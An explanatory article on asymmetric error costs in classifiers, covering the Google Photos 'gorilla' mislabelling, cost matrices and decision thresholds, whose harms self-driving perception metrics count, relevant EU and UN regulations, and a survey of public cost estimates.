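# Asymmetric moral costs in perception and classification systems

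## What does a classifier assume about the cost of its mistakes?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each thing it examines to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers sort spam from ordinary mail, pick out pedestrians in a car's camera images and compare strangers' faces with police photographs. All of them make mistakes, and some mistakes do more harm than others. A car that brakes for a shadow annoys its passengers, while one that mistakes a pedestrian for empty road may kill someone. Machine learning researchers call the study of such differences cost-sensitive learning. The mathematics of how a system should act once someone has put figures on the harms is old and fairly settled, but there is much less agreement about whose harms the figures should include and who gets to choose them.

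### The Google Photos case

In May 2015, Google released Google Photos, an app that stores pictures and sorts them by content. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in Brooklyn, found that the app had filed pictures of him and a Black friend under "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter, and Google apologised. The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) quotes Yonatan Zunger, the executive who answered him, calling the error "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen".

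In the summer of 2015, Google Photos labelled Black people "gorillas". It also mistook dogs for horses and clocks for hubcaps, and labelled a picture of someone's bloody elbow "food", according to *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People 'Gorillas'* (2015), a news report reposted by Time.Graphics. Those other errors are funny, or at worst irritating, but calling Black people apes repeats a centuries-old racist insult, whether or not anyone at Google meant it. A tally of wrong labels counts all these errors equally.

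Google responded by removing the label. In January 2018 WIRED, in *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*, tested the app on 40,000 images and got no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", though it still found baboons and orangutans. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was blocking all four words. In May 2023 The New York Times, in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, searched a collection of 44 images and found that neither Google's app nor Apple's retrieved any primates except lemurs. A Google spokesman told the paper that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, guessed that both companies could by then tell apes from people but feared that a mistake would damage their reputations.

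That appears to be the latest published test, and it may be out of date. Google has since combined the app's older search with its Gemini language models. Shah's *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (June 2026) reports complaints that the new search struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. Either a surviving block or a poor search engine could explain this, and the same users complained about failed searches for text. Google still seems to suppress some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user whose searches for "cannabis" returned nothing while "hemp" worked. It is unclear whether Google still suppresses "gorilla" in late 2026.

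### From image to label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition, passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces one score for each label the system can assign. These scores can be any size, so a final step turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0.1 for "dog", "horse" and "hubcap" become 66%, 24% and 10%. By default, the program then outputs the most probable label.

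During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's settings to minimise a quantity called the loss over a set of labelled examples. Engineers choose what the loss measures. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists mostly from the aircraft, rail and car industries, lists the loss function and the performance measure among the choices that each introduce a bias into the result. It gives error rate, mean square error and log-likelihood as examples of such measures. In their standard forms, none of these has a term for the consequences of a mistake, such as a collision or an insult.

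Image classifiers are usually trained using log-likelihood, which treats all wrong labels alike. The loss on one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the picture shows a person and the network gave "person" 20%, the loss is 1.61 whether the other 80% went to "dancer" or to "gorilla".

Engineers can add class weights, multipliers that make errors on one class count for more during training. However, *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports two applications in which weighting errors unequally in training backfired, a problem discussed in a later section. Engineers can instead leave the probabilities alone and change what the system does with them.

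### The cost matrix

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard account of that second way. It starts from a cost matrix, a table with a row for each label the system might give and a column for each label that might be correct. Here is one for a car that must decide whether a person is ahead. The 99 is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Truth: person | Truth: empty road |
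|---|---|---|
| Label "person" (brake) | 0 | 1 |
| Label "empty road" (drive on) | 99 | 0 |

The costs need not be money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as other possibilities. To choose a label, the system takes each row in turn, multiplies every cost in it by the probability of the corresponding truth, and adds up the results:

expected cost of label i = Σⱼ P(j | x) × C(i, j)

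Here x is the image, P(j | x) is the probability that j is the true label given that image, and C(i, j) is the cost of giving label i when the true label is j. The best label is the one with the lowest expected cost, which may not be the most probable. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

Suppose that every correct label costs 0 and every mistake costs 1. The expected cost of label i is then 1 − P(i | x), the combined probability of all the other labels. Choosing the most probable label minimizes this cost, so it is the right policy when all mistakes cost the same. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* points out that the average cost over a set of test images is then the error rate.

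The reverse also holds. If correct labels cost nothing and choosing the most probable label is the best policy whatever the probabilities, then every mistake must cost the same. When two labels have a probability of 50% each, choosing either must have the same expected cost, so mistaking the first for the second must cost as much as mistaking the second for the first. When three labels have a probability of one third each, all three choices must have the same expected cost, so the costs of confusing different pairs must match too. Choosing the most probable label therefore deserves the name "equal-cost rule".

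Neural networks by default choose the most probable label, which assumes that all mistakes cost the same, even if the engineer never thought about costs. *What should AI see?* (2022), a paper on how to value confusions between classes in automated driving, makes this point and gives a small example of the alternative. Suppose mistaking a dog for street costs 2 and mistaking street for a dog costs 1. If the network gives "street" 60% and "dog" 40%, the default rule picks "street". But the expected cost of "street" is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and that of "dog" is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so "dog" is the better label.

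Researchers have usually assumed equal costs too. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* cites a survey by Jamain and Hand in which most studies comparing classification methods did so. The paper argues that such studies may be solving the wrong problem, and that the true costs are often unknown and can change over time. When nobody can estimate the costs, a system might sometimes decline to label, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed. A later section discusses that idea.

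Even a carefully chosen cost matrix can be too coarse. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, reports that an iPhone filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". A white colleague's children had received the same label. Both errors fall in the same cell of the matrix, person labelled as animal, but only the first echoes a racist insult. Elkan allows costs to vary from case to case. When a bank approves a fraudulent payment, for example, it loses the amount of that payment. A photograph, however, comes with no such figure for how badly a label will hurt.

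Assigning zero cost to every correct answer can also make a cost matrix inconsistent. The matrix supplied with a well-known German credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. Elkan shows that these figures are inconsistent. Refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both entries in the "refuse" row should be equal. If a default loses the bank 5 units and a repaid loan earns it 1, a bank with one customer in each of the matrix's four cells loses 4 units, while a bank with four customers who borrow and repay gains 4. The difference is 8, but the matrix makes it 6.

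The slip makes the total harm wrong but doesn't change the decisions. A decision depends only on how much worse the wrong label is than the right one for each possible truth, and those differences are 5 and 1 under either way of counting. Assigning zero to correct answers is therefore a harmless convention for choosing labels, so long as "the cost of a miss" means how much worse a miss is than a detection, but it can mislead when adding up the total harm a system does.

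### The decision threshold

Many systems face only two options, to act or not to act. Let p be the probability that the thing they look for is present. Acting when it is absent is a false positive, or false alarm. Failing to act when it is present is a false negative, or miss. With correct answers costing zero, the two expected costs are:

acting: (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

not acting: p × cost of a false negative

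Acting is the better choice when the first is no larger than the second. Rearranging for p gives the decision threshold t, the probability above which the system should act:

t = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold for braking is 50%. In the car's matrix a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. Suppose the network gives a 2% probability that there is a person ahead. Driving on has an expected cost of 0.02 × 99 = 1.98, and braking has an expected cost of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the car should brake. Under the equal-cost rule, the car would drive on at any probability below 50%. At 49%, driving on has an expected cost of 48.5, compared with 0.51 for braking.

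With such a low threshold, about 99 in 100 of the cases where the probability is just above 1% will be false alarms. On these figures the detector is working as it should, though someone who counts needless stops will think it is broken.

### Counting errors

Counts make the effect on a whole system easier to follow. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 camera images, 100 of which contain a person. The base rate, the share of images that contain a person, is 1%. The results below are invented.

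| | Person present | No person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,540 | 9,550 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 90 out of 450, or 20%. Lowering the decision threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision.

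This detector makes 370 errors, of which 10 are misses and 360 are false alarms. A detector that never sounds an alarm makes only 100 errors, all misses, so it is more accurate (99% against 96.3%) despite being useless. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the useless detector's errors are equivalent to 9,900 false alarms, and the working detector's to 990 + 360 = 1,350. The working detector is better whenever a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. For rare and serious events, then, high accuracy is very weak evidence that a detector is useful.

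Precision also depends on where people use the detector. On a quieter road, where only 10 images in 10,000 contain a person, the same detector would still find 90% of them, or nine. It would also still sound a false alarm on about 3.6% of the empty images, or about 363, so its precision would fall from 20% to about 2%.

### Reading a threshold backwards

Operators rarely publish a cost matrix, but some of them publish a threshold, and the formula also runs in reverse. If a system acts above probability t, the ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost at which that threshold would be optimal is:

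implied cost ratio = (1 − t) ÷ t

A threshold of 1% fits a setting where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At 20% a miss is 4 times as bad, and at 50% the two are equally bad. At 90% a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. The threshold may be a factory setting that nobody thought about, so the ratio isn't evidence of what anyone at the company believed, but it does give people a figure to argue over.

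The threshold formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the cases given a probability of 10% should be real. Calibration alone does not make a detector useful, because one that gave every image in the table above a probability of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish real cases from the others.

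Many systems do not produce calibrated probabilities. Face-recognition software commonly gives a similarity score for two pictures, but a score of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that they show the same person. Elkan describes a related fault in naive Bayes classifiers, a simple older method. Their probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although the classifiers usually rank cases correctly. He advises finding the right cut-off for such a classifier by experiment.

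The same approach corrects the implied cost ratio. Suppose an alarm sounds when the score reaches 0.8. If that score is read as a probability, the implied ratio is 0.25, which treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. But if the operator checks past cases that scored about 0.8 and finds that only 2% were real, the true threshold is 2%. The implied ratio is then 49, which treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

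A change in the base rate can also make accurate probabilities wrong. Suppose engineers train a detector on images of which half contain people, then install it where 1% do. Elkan proves an exact correction for cases where people and empty roads look the same as before and only the proportions differ. The odds that any given image contains a person have fallen by a factor of 99, from even to 1 to 99, so the detector's reported odds must be divided by 99. A reported probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The uncorrected probability is more than ten times the correct one.

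Google's block on "gorilla" amounts to a threshold that no probability can reach. With t at 100%, the implied cost ratio is zero, so failing to label a real gorilla has no weight relative to labeling a person as one. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, defended removing the label "at least for a while". She told The New York Times that how often anyone needs to label a gorilla has to be weighed against the harm of perpetuating a stereotype. She added that with billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will come to light.

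Her argument supports a very high threshold more clearly than a total block. If the insult were a million times as bad as an unlabelled gorilla, the app should still apply the label whenever it was more than 99.9999% sure. But that requires probabilities accurate to one part in a million, and the app's failure gives little reason to expect them. Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training images included too few Black people, so the network had learned too little about what darker-skinned people look like. Google has not said how confident the network was when it labelled Alciné and his friend. A sensible cost matrix would have blocked the label if the network's confidence was 55%, but even a million-to-one matrix would have allowed it at 99.99999%.

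## Whose harm does the cost count?

The car's matrix in the previous section makes hitting a person 99 times as bad as a needless stop, but it does not show who is harmed in each case. The people in the car, the person on the road and the driver behind can all be hurt, and the threshold for braking depends heavily on whose harm the engineer counts.

### Splitting the costs

An engineer can divide each cost in a cost matrix into the part that falls on the system, its users or its operator, and the part that falls on third parties. Third parties are people who are affected by an error but neither operate nor use the system. Own-standpoint scoring leaves out their part.

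Suppose, again with invented figures, that a needless stop costs the occupants 1, for the jolt and the lost time, and that hitting a person costs them 5, for the shock and the damage to the car. The threshold formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 5), so the car should brake only if the probability of a person ahead is above about 17%. At 10% it should drive on, because the expected cost to the occupants is 0.5 for driving on and 0.9 for braking.

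A collision would harm the person on the road far more. If it does them 9,994 units of harm, its total cost is 9,999. The threshold then falls to 1 in 10,000, even though the camera image and the network's probabilities haven't changed.

Needless stops can also hurt third parties, since a following driver may hit the car from behind. If that risk adds 19 to the average cost of a needless stop, bringing it to 20, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 10,019, or about 0.2%.

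| Harm counted | Needless stop | Hitting a person | Brake above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants only | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Occupants and pedestrian | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Occupants, pedestrian and following driver | 20 | 9,999 | 0.2% |

At a 0.1% probability that a pedestrian is ahead, a car will brake if its cost function includes harm to the pedestrian but not to the driver behind, and will drive on if it includes harm to everyone. Including more people therefore doesn't always lead to more braking. But a braking threshold based only on harm to the occupants is still more than 80 times too high.

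Own-standpoint scoring gives the right threshold only if the system's side bears the same share of both costs. The occupants bear a twentieth of the cost of a needless stop but only about one part in 2,000 of the cost of a collision. For 17% to be correct, a needless stop would have to cost about 2,000 in total, nearly all of it borne by the driver behind. That is a fifth of the pedestrian's harm, equivalent to one needless stop in five killing someone. Own-standpoint scoring can also make the threshold too low. When a face-recognition search leads police to the wrong man, he bears most of the cost of the false alarm, so scoring from the police's standpoint undercounts it.

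Legal liability narrows the gap, because damages turn part of the victim's harm into a cost for the operator. If a company expects to pay 1,000 for each person its car hits, its own cost from a miss rises from 5 to 1,005 and the threshold drops to about 0.1%. That would be close to the right threshold in this case, but only because the expected payment happens to be close to the victim's loss. In other cases, the payment may be much more or much less than the loss.

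### One network, three matrices

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, used a real network to test different standpoints. The team came from the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen, and Volkswagen paid for part of the work. They used DeepLabv3+, a network that labels every pixel of an image, without retraining it. Others had already trained it on Cityscapes, a collection of urban street photographs with 19 object classes. The team sorted the classes into six groups and wrote matrices giving the cost of mistaking one group for another, on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

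Their "altruistic" matrix gives priority to everyone in traffic, pedestrians most of all. Their "egoistic" matrix covers only the car passenger's safety and comfort. For comparison, they used the equal-cost rule, which they call "robotistic". They also set the cost of predicting "sky" so high that the network would never use that label, reasoning that overlooking the sky endangers nobody.

The team measured the results separately for the part of the image where road is usually the most common class and the part where pavement is. These are the figures for pixels showing a person:

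| Matrix | Street: recall | Street: precision | Pavement: recall | Pavement: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 99.86% | 39.42% |
| Equal-cost | 94.98% | 89.87% | 93.93% | 88.36% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 54.81% | 95.07% |

For every 1,000 pixels in the street region that show a person, the altruistic matrix misses 2 and wrongly labels about 1,430 other pixels as people. The equal-cost rule misses 50 and wrongly labels about 107. The egoistic matrix misses 299 and wrongly labels about 46.

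Switching from the equal-cost rule to the altruistic matrix therefore avoids 48 missed person pixels but adds about 1,320 false ones. That is worthwhile if missing a person pixel is more than about 27 times as bad as falsely detecting one, which is easy to believe when a miss could mean running somebody over. Switching from the equal-cost rule to the egoistic matrix avoids 61 false person pixels but misses another 249. If only errors about people count, this makes sense only if a false person pixel is at least about four times as bad as a missed one.

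The network produced the same list of probabilities for each pixel under all three matrices, which only changed how the final step turned that list into a label. As with the dog and the street in the previous section, the final step may not choose the most probable label. If a pixel is 60% likely to show a person and 40% likely to show a building, it is labeled as building when mistaking a building for a person has ten times the cost of the reverse.

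Something like this seems to explain the egoistic results. Driving into a building is dangerous for a passenger, and the egoistic matrix finds 99.93% of the building pixels in the street region. But only about 15% of the pixels it labels "building" there are buildings, compared with 81% under the equal-cost rule. It also explains an apparent conflict with the braking example, where own-standpoint scoring gave a threshold of 17% and so made the car more careful than the equal-cost rule would. The only alternative to a person in that example was an empty road, and even a selfish passenger would rather stop than hit someone. In the street photographs, the alternative can also be a wall, which is dangerous for the passenger to hit.

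This also makes the egoistic figures hard to interpret. A person labelled "building" lowers recall as much as a person labelled "road", yet a car would presumably stop for a building. The experiment did not include route planning or braking, so its results cannot be converted into a number of collisions. The missed pixels mostly belonged to people partly hidden behind cars or around corners, and a car that detects half a pedestrian may still stop. Chan and colleagues also counted the regions that the network missed entirely, and found the same pattern. The network missed almost no people under the altruistic matrix, while under the egoistic one it rarely assigned the "person" label unless its confidence was very high.

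The matrices also do not represent anyone's considered views. The researchers made them up for the experiment and warn that they are not accurate portraits of egoism or altruism. Several members of the team later asked the public for figures in the survey behind *What should AI see?*, which the next section covers. The 2019 experiment does show that the choice of standpoint can raise recall for people on the pavement from 55% to nearly 100% without any change to the network.

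### Lenders, applicants and everyone else

Any classifier that makes decisions about people has this conflict, including those outside cars. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that a loss function depends on whose perspective the engineer adopts, using a loan as an example. The lender wants to approve applicants who will probably repay. The applicant wants approval regardless. Society wants the lender not to discriminate by race or gender. The usual loss function rewards correct predictions of repayment, which matches only the lender's wishes.

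The German credit matrix in the previous section includes only the lender's losses. When a good applicant is refused, it includes the bank's lost profit but not the harm to the applicant who could not start a business or fix a roof.

In the braking example, a change of standpoint changed only the figures in the cost table, but in the loan example it changes the table's structure. Refusal harms an applicant who simply wants the money, and approval does not, whether or not the bank has predicted repayment correctly, so accuracy has no value to the applicant. This is a simplification, since a loan that someone cannot repay may ruin them too. Society's concern for fairness does not fit into a matrix of predicted and actual outcomes, because fairness is a comparison between groups. To include it, the engineer has to let the cost depend on who the applicant is, or add a separate limit. Varshney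 suggests borrowing the four-fifths rule from discrimination law, so that the expected harm to a protected group stays within a fixed ratio of the harm to everyone else.

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) describe an example from their own work on loans for solar panels in rural India. The application forms included surnames, which strongly indicate religion and caste in that region. Using the surname improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points, which reduced the lender's loss, but it also made the decisions less fair, which increased the loss to society. They note that deleting the surname would not have been enough, because other answers on the form may be correlated with it.

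### Scoring mistakes by what they do to the car

Most tests of the detectors in self-driving cars don't score errors from any particular road user's point of view. The standard score, mean average precision, combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds and averages the result over the types of object. It penalises a missed parked car far down the road as much as a missed car braking just ahead. Researchers have therefore designed scores that give more weight to the errors that matter for driving, usually by measuring them from the self-driving car's position.

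A score centred on the vehicle can still account for people outside it, because a pedestrian the car is about to hit is close to the car and in its path. Whether the score captures harm to others depends on exactly what it measures.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measure how far an error changes the car's plans. They trained a neural network, the planner, to predict where a car will go over the next few seconds, using recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. They then run the planner twice on each scene, once with the true positions of all objects and once with the detector's output. For each moment in the near future this yields two sets of probabilities for the car's position, P with the true objects and Q with the detected ones. The score adds up the difference between them at each moment:

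D(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here x ranges over the car's possible positions. A perfect detector scores zero. In the scene where a leading detector of the time scored best on this measure, it had detected several people who were not there. The car was waiting at a light, so these false detections did not affect its planning. The good score seems right from anybody's standpoint, although Philion and colleagues add that an autonomous taxi needs to detect people on the pavement accurately.

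The planner learned from human drivers, who brake for pedestrians, so its behavior reflects some concern for third parties. But the score measures how much the car's movements change and has no term for the effect on people. Suppose the planner gives a 90% chance of stopping when a person is detected ahead and a 10% chance otherwise. Missing a real person lowers the chance from 90% to 10%, while detecting a person who isn't there raises it from 10% to 90%. With natural logarithms, both errors score about 1.76, even though only the first may kill someone.

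The planner also has no direct information about what an object is. Its input has eight layers, three for the map and five for the outlines of detected objects at successive moments. It can distinguish a person from a post only by size, position and movement.

Philion and colleagues checked their score against human judgement by showing online workers pairs of flawed detections of the same scene and asking which was more dangerous. The workers agreed with the new score in 79% of the 730 responses and with an established score in 21%. The researchers had named the car "Herbie" so that the workers would empathise with it. The result is therefore decent evidence that the score matches people's sense of danger to the car, but weaker evidence that it matches their sense of danger to a pedestrian.

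Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the size of a change in plan is a poor guide to its consequences. A car may take a wide, harmless detour around a traffic cone that does not exist, or swerve slightly and hit a real one. They instead use the planner's own utility function, the formula it uses to rank possible actions. They take the action that would be best given the truth and measure how much an error reduces the planner's preference for that action over the alternatives.

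Engineers can include the victim's harm in the utility function by giving collisions with people as high a cost as they like. This raises the formula's score for both kinds of error but does not make a miss any worse than a false alarm, at least when there are only two actions to choose from. In the braking example, suppose stopping for an empty road costs 1 and driving into a person costs 9,999. When there is a person ahead, stopping is better than driving on by 9,999. If the detector misses the person, the planner rates stopping as worse by 1, so its preference has shifted by 10,000. When the road is empty, driving on is better by 1. If the detector reports a person who isn't there, the planner rates driving on as worse by 9,999, which is again a shift of 10,000. With the occupants-only costs, both errors score 6. The score measures how far an error shifts the planner's preference, which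 is useful to know but is not the harm that follows.

The choice of planner matters too. Li and Yang compare two cars travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that the detector has missed. One car is set up for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop, while the other is set up for safety and needs about 20. For the comfortable car, missing the obstacle is worst at 30 metres, because at 20 or 25 it would have hit the obstacle anyway. They present this as a strength of the score, and it is one for finding faults in a detector. But if the obstacle were a person, a collision at 25 metres would be the fault of the comfort setting, which the score treats as fixed. Braking late would also have reduced the speed of the impact, which matters a great deal to the person hit.

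### People whom the scores overlook

Later scores from 2025 and 2026 measure physical quantities more directly, and several have blind spots that fall on third parties.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If neither the car nor the object is accelerating, the required braking is

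a = v² ÷ (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the speed at which the car is closing in, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 14 metres per second and 30 metres from a stationary object, the result is 3.8 metres per second squared. On their scale this is "moderate", just below the "critical" band that begins at 4. The formula is the same for every type of object, so it is 3.8 for a child and 3.8 for a parked van. (If the miss continues as the car approaches, the score rises, again equally for both.) They report results only for cars and trucks.

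The formula gives a missed object behind the car a score of zero, and in Li and Yang's tests both their own score and the earlier planner-based one ignored such misses. That makes sense for assessing what the car might run into, but the following driver in the braking example is behind the car, and a system that doesn't know about that driver cannot judge how dangerous a sudden stop would be. Kaul and colleagues do penalise phantom objects, by adding up the speed that the car loses in braking for them. In one case a phantom lasted 19 seconds and the car lost 7.2 metres per second. The calculation counts this effect on the car but ignores whether anyone was close behind. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for picking out errors that deserve a closer look and say that the scores are not suitable for certifying safety.

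A planning-based score by Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, has a similar gap. If a detector places an object closer than it is, the car tends to stop early. They class this as a safe error, which it is for the object in front, but not necessarily for others. They also leave hidden objects out of the score, on the grounds that these often have little effect on planning. But in *The Ethical Dilemma*, the network tended to miss partly hidden people, and someone stepping out from behind a parked van is hidden until shortly before the car needs to brake.

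These formulas also suit pedestrians badly because pedestrians move differently from cars. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) used simulated accidents and near-accidents to test several existing rules for deciding which objects a car must not miss. The best-known rule, time to collision, flags an object if it will meet the car within a few seconds at present speeds. It found only 3% of the pedestrians who counted as critical, though nearly all its flags were correct. Another rule found 97% of them, but more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. The team's own rule, which allows for pedestrians turning or stopping abruptly, found 45%, and 96% of its flags were correct. These percentages are rough because there is no agreed definition of a critical pedestrian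 and the labels in this test came from other formulas. The gap between 3% and 45% is still large enough to suggest that rules designed for two vehicles protect pedestrians poorly.

Vehicle-centred scores can still be useful to third parties, because fewer collisions benefit everyone who would have been involved in them. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, changed a training loss to give more weight to the side of each object that faces the car, since underestimating how close that side is can lead to a crash. Adding this loss to an existing driving model cut its collision rate by nearly 30%. In earlier simulations, a score they built on the same idea had a correlation of 0.93 with the collision rate, against 0.70 for mean average precision. But a collision rate counts a scraped truck and a dead cyclist as one collision each, and weighting by closeness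 doesn't distinguish them either.

### Scores that count the person hit

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues at the University of Tübingen argue in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025, first presented in 2020) that safety concerns other road users as well as the people in the car. They estimate how fast the car would hit an object that the detector missed, and treat people without a crumple zone, such as cyclists, separately from people in vehicles. They then multiply the detector's score by a factor that depends on the likely injury. The factor is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. Missing a single cyclist in the car's path can therefore reduce the whole score to zero.

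The group's newer score, from *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), replaces these steps with statistics from real accidents. It multiplies the urgency of each missed object by the severity of the collision it could cause. For a pedestrian, severity depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. With speed entered in km/h, the formula gives a 30-year-old hit at 50 km/h a 3% chance of dying and an 80-year-old a 29% chance. The score also counts vehicles behind the car to account for rear-end collisions, so it covers both third parties in the braking example.

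At lower speeds, where the chance of serious injury is below 50%, Gamerdinger and colleagues treat the pedestrian as unharmed and put the miss in a band they describe as safe or involving minor damage to bodywork. By their own formula, a 30-year-old hit at 35 km/h has a 37% chance of serious injury. The miss still receives some weight, but the band's description leaves out a substantial risk to the pedestrian. An expected cost would multiply the probability of injury by the harm, with no cut-off.

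Both Tübingen scores show that including harm to people outside the car is technically easy, because the accident statistics exist and the calculations are short. Neither score was used to compare an occupants-only count with a full count in a car that plans and brakes. That experiment would show how many injuries depend on whose harm is counted.

### What the law requires

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry said that protecting individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. Chan and colleagues remark that someone could read this as a ban on ever mistaking a human for another object. A cost matrix can't implement that ban literally, because it would need an infinite cost for missing a person, which lowers the threshold for labeling a pixel as a person to zero. The final step of a neural network never gives any label a probability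 of exactly zero, so the system would label every pixel of every image as a person and the car would never move.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, takes a more workable approach. A driving system may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of the lives of people outside it. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by their personal characteristics. The age-dependent formula in *EPSM* probably does not conflict with this, because engineers use it to grade detectors after they have run, and it gives older people extra weight only because they are easier to injure. A car that used the same formula to choose whom to hit probably would conflict with the regulation.

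UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to be free of unreasonable risks for both the occupants and other road users. It does not rank one group above the other.

The EU rule is hard to reconcile with a matrix that gives no weight to a pedestrian's death, but it does not settle what the threshold should be. The rule compares lives with lives, whereas most braking decisions involve weighing a small risk to someone's life against a jolt, a delay and a small risk to the driver behind. A manufacturer could count everyone's life equally and still defend a threshold of 0.01%, 0.2% or 1%, depending on how bad it considers a needless stop.

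## Who should set the costs, and what figures do people give?

A manufacturer can obey the EU rule with braking thresholds that differ a hundredfold, so somebody has to pick a figure. One option is to ask the public. *What should AI see?* reports an online survey, run between June 2019 and November 2020, in which 520 people gave 5,045 answers about the mistakes a self-driving car's software might make.

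### A survey of street photographs

Each question showed a street photograph with one object highlighted, such as a pedestrian. The team had sorted everything in the pictures into six groups, including drivable ground, people and moving objects. The respondent used sliders to rate how serious it would be if the software put the highlighted object in each of the five wrong groups. Mistaking a car for a bus had a reference cost of 1. Each step on the slider multiplied the cost by ten, up to 1,000,000, which the survey described as "fatal".

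The survey randomly assigned each person to answer either as a passenger in the self-driving car or as someone outside it. The outsiders put the average cost of mistaking a person for road at 10^5.51, or about 324,000. The passengers put it at 10^4.74, or about 55,000.

The researchers averaged the powers of ten rather than the costs themselves, which makes these averages lower. For example, answers of 10,000 and 1,000,000 average to 100,000 instead of 505,000. This stops a few extreme answers from dominating, but it also reduces the influence of people who consider a mistake fatal.

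To test whether passengers and outsiders differed, the researchers compared the variation between the two groups with the variation within them, across the whole cost matrix. They then randomly shuffled the "passenger" and "outsider" tags up to a million times, repeating the calculation each time. Only 0.52% of the shuffles produced a bigger difference than the real one (p = 0.0052). When they ran the same test on women and men, no shuffle produced a bigger difference. Women put the cost of mistaking a person for road at about 447,000 (10^5.65) and men at about 40,000 (10^4.60), an elevenfold gap, compared with a sixfold gap between outsiders and passengers.

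The evidence is probably a little weaker than those percentages suggest. The average respondent answered nearly ten questions, and the test appears to shuffle answers rather than people. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so chance differences between groups are larger than this kind of test allows for.

### Higher costs but more missed people

The researchers then put each group's average costs into the decision rule of a DeepLabv3+ network and tested the network on Cityscapes images. They also counted the people it missed within a car's stopping distance, which they took to be 46.5 metres at 50 km/h and 20.6 metres at 30 km/h. A person counted as detected if the network correctly labelled more than half of their pixels.

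| Source of the costs | Person recall | Person precision | People missed within 46.5 m | People missed within 20.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 94.6% | 85.0% | 534 | 77 |
| Outsiders | 93.7% | 86.2% | 607 | 82 |
| Men | 94.2% | 85.6% | 550 | 79 |
| Women | 94.0% | 86.0% | 599 | 81 |
| Equal-cost rule | 91.8% | 88.2% | 745 | 90 |

The network found more people with every group's figures than with the equal-cost rule. But it missed more people with the outsiders' figures than with the passengers', even though the outsiders rated missing a person as more serious. The same happened with women and men.

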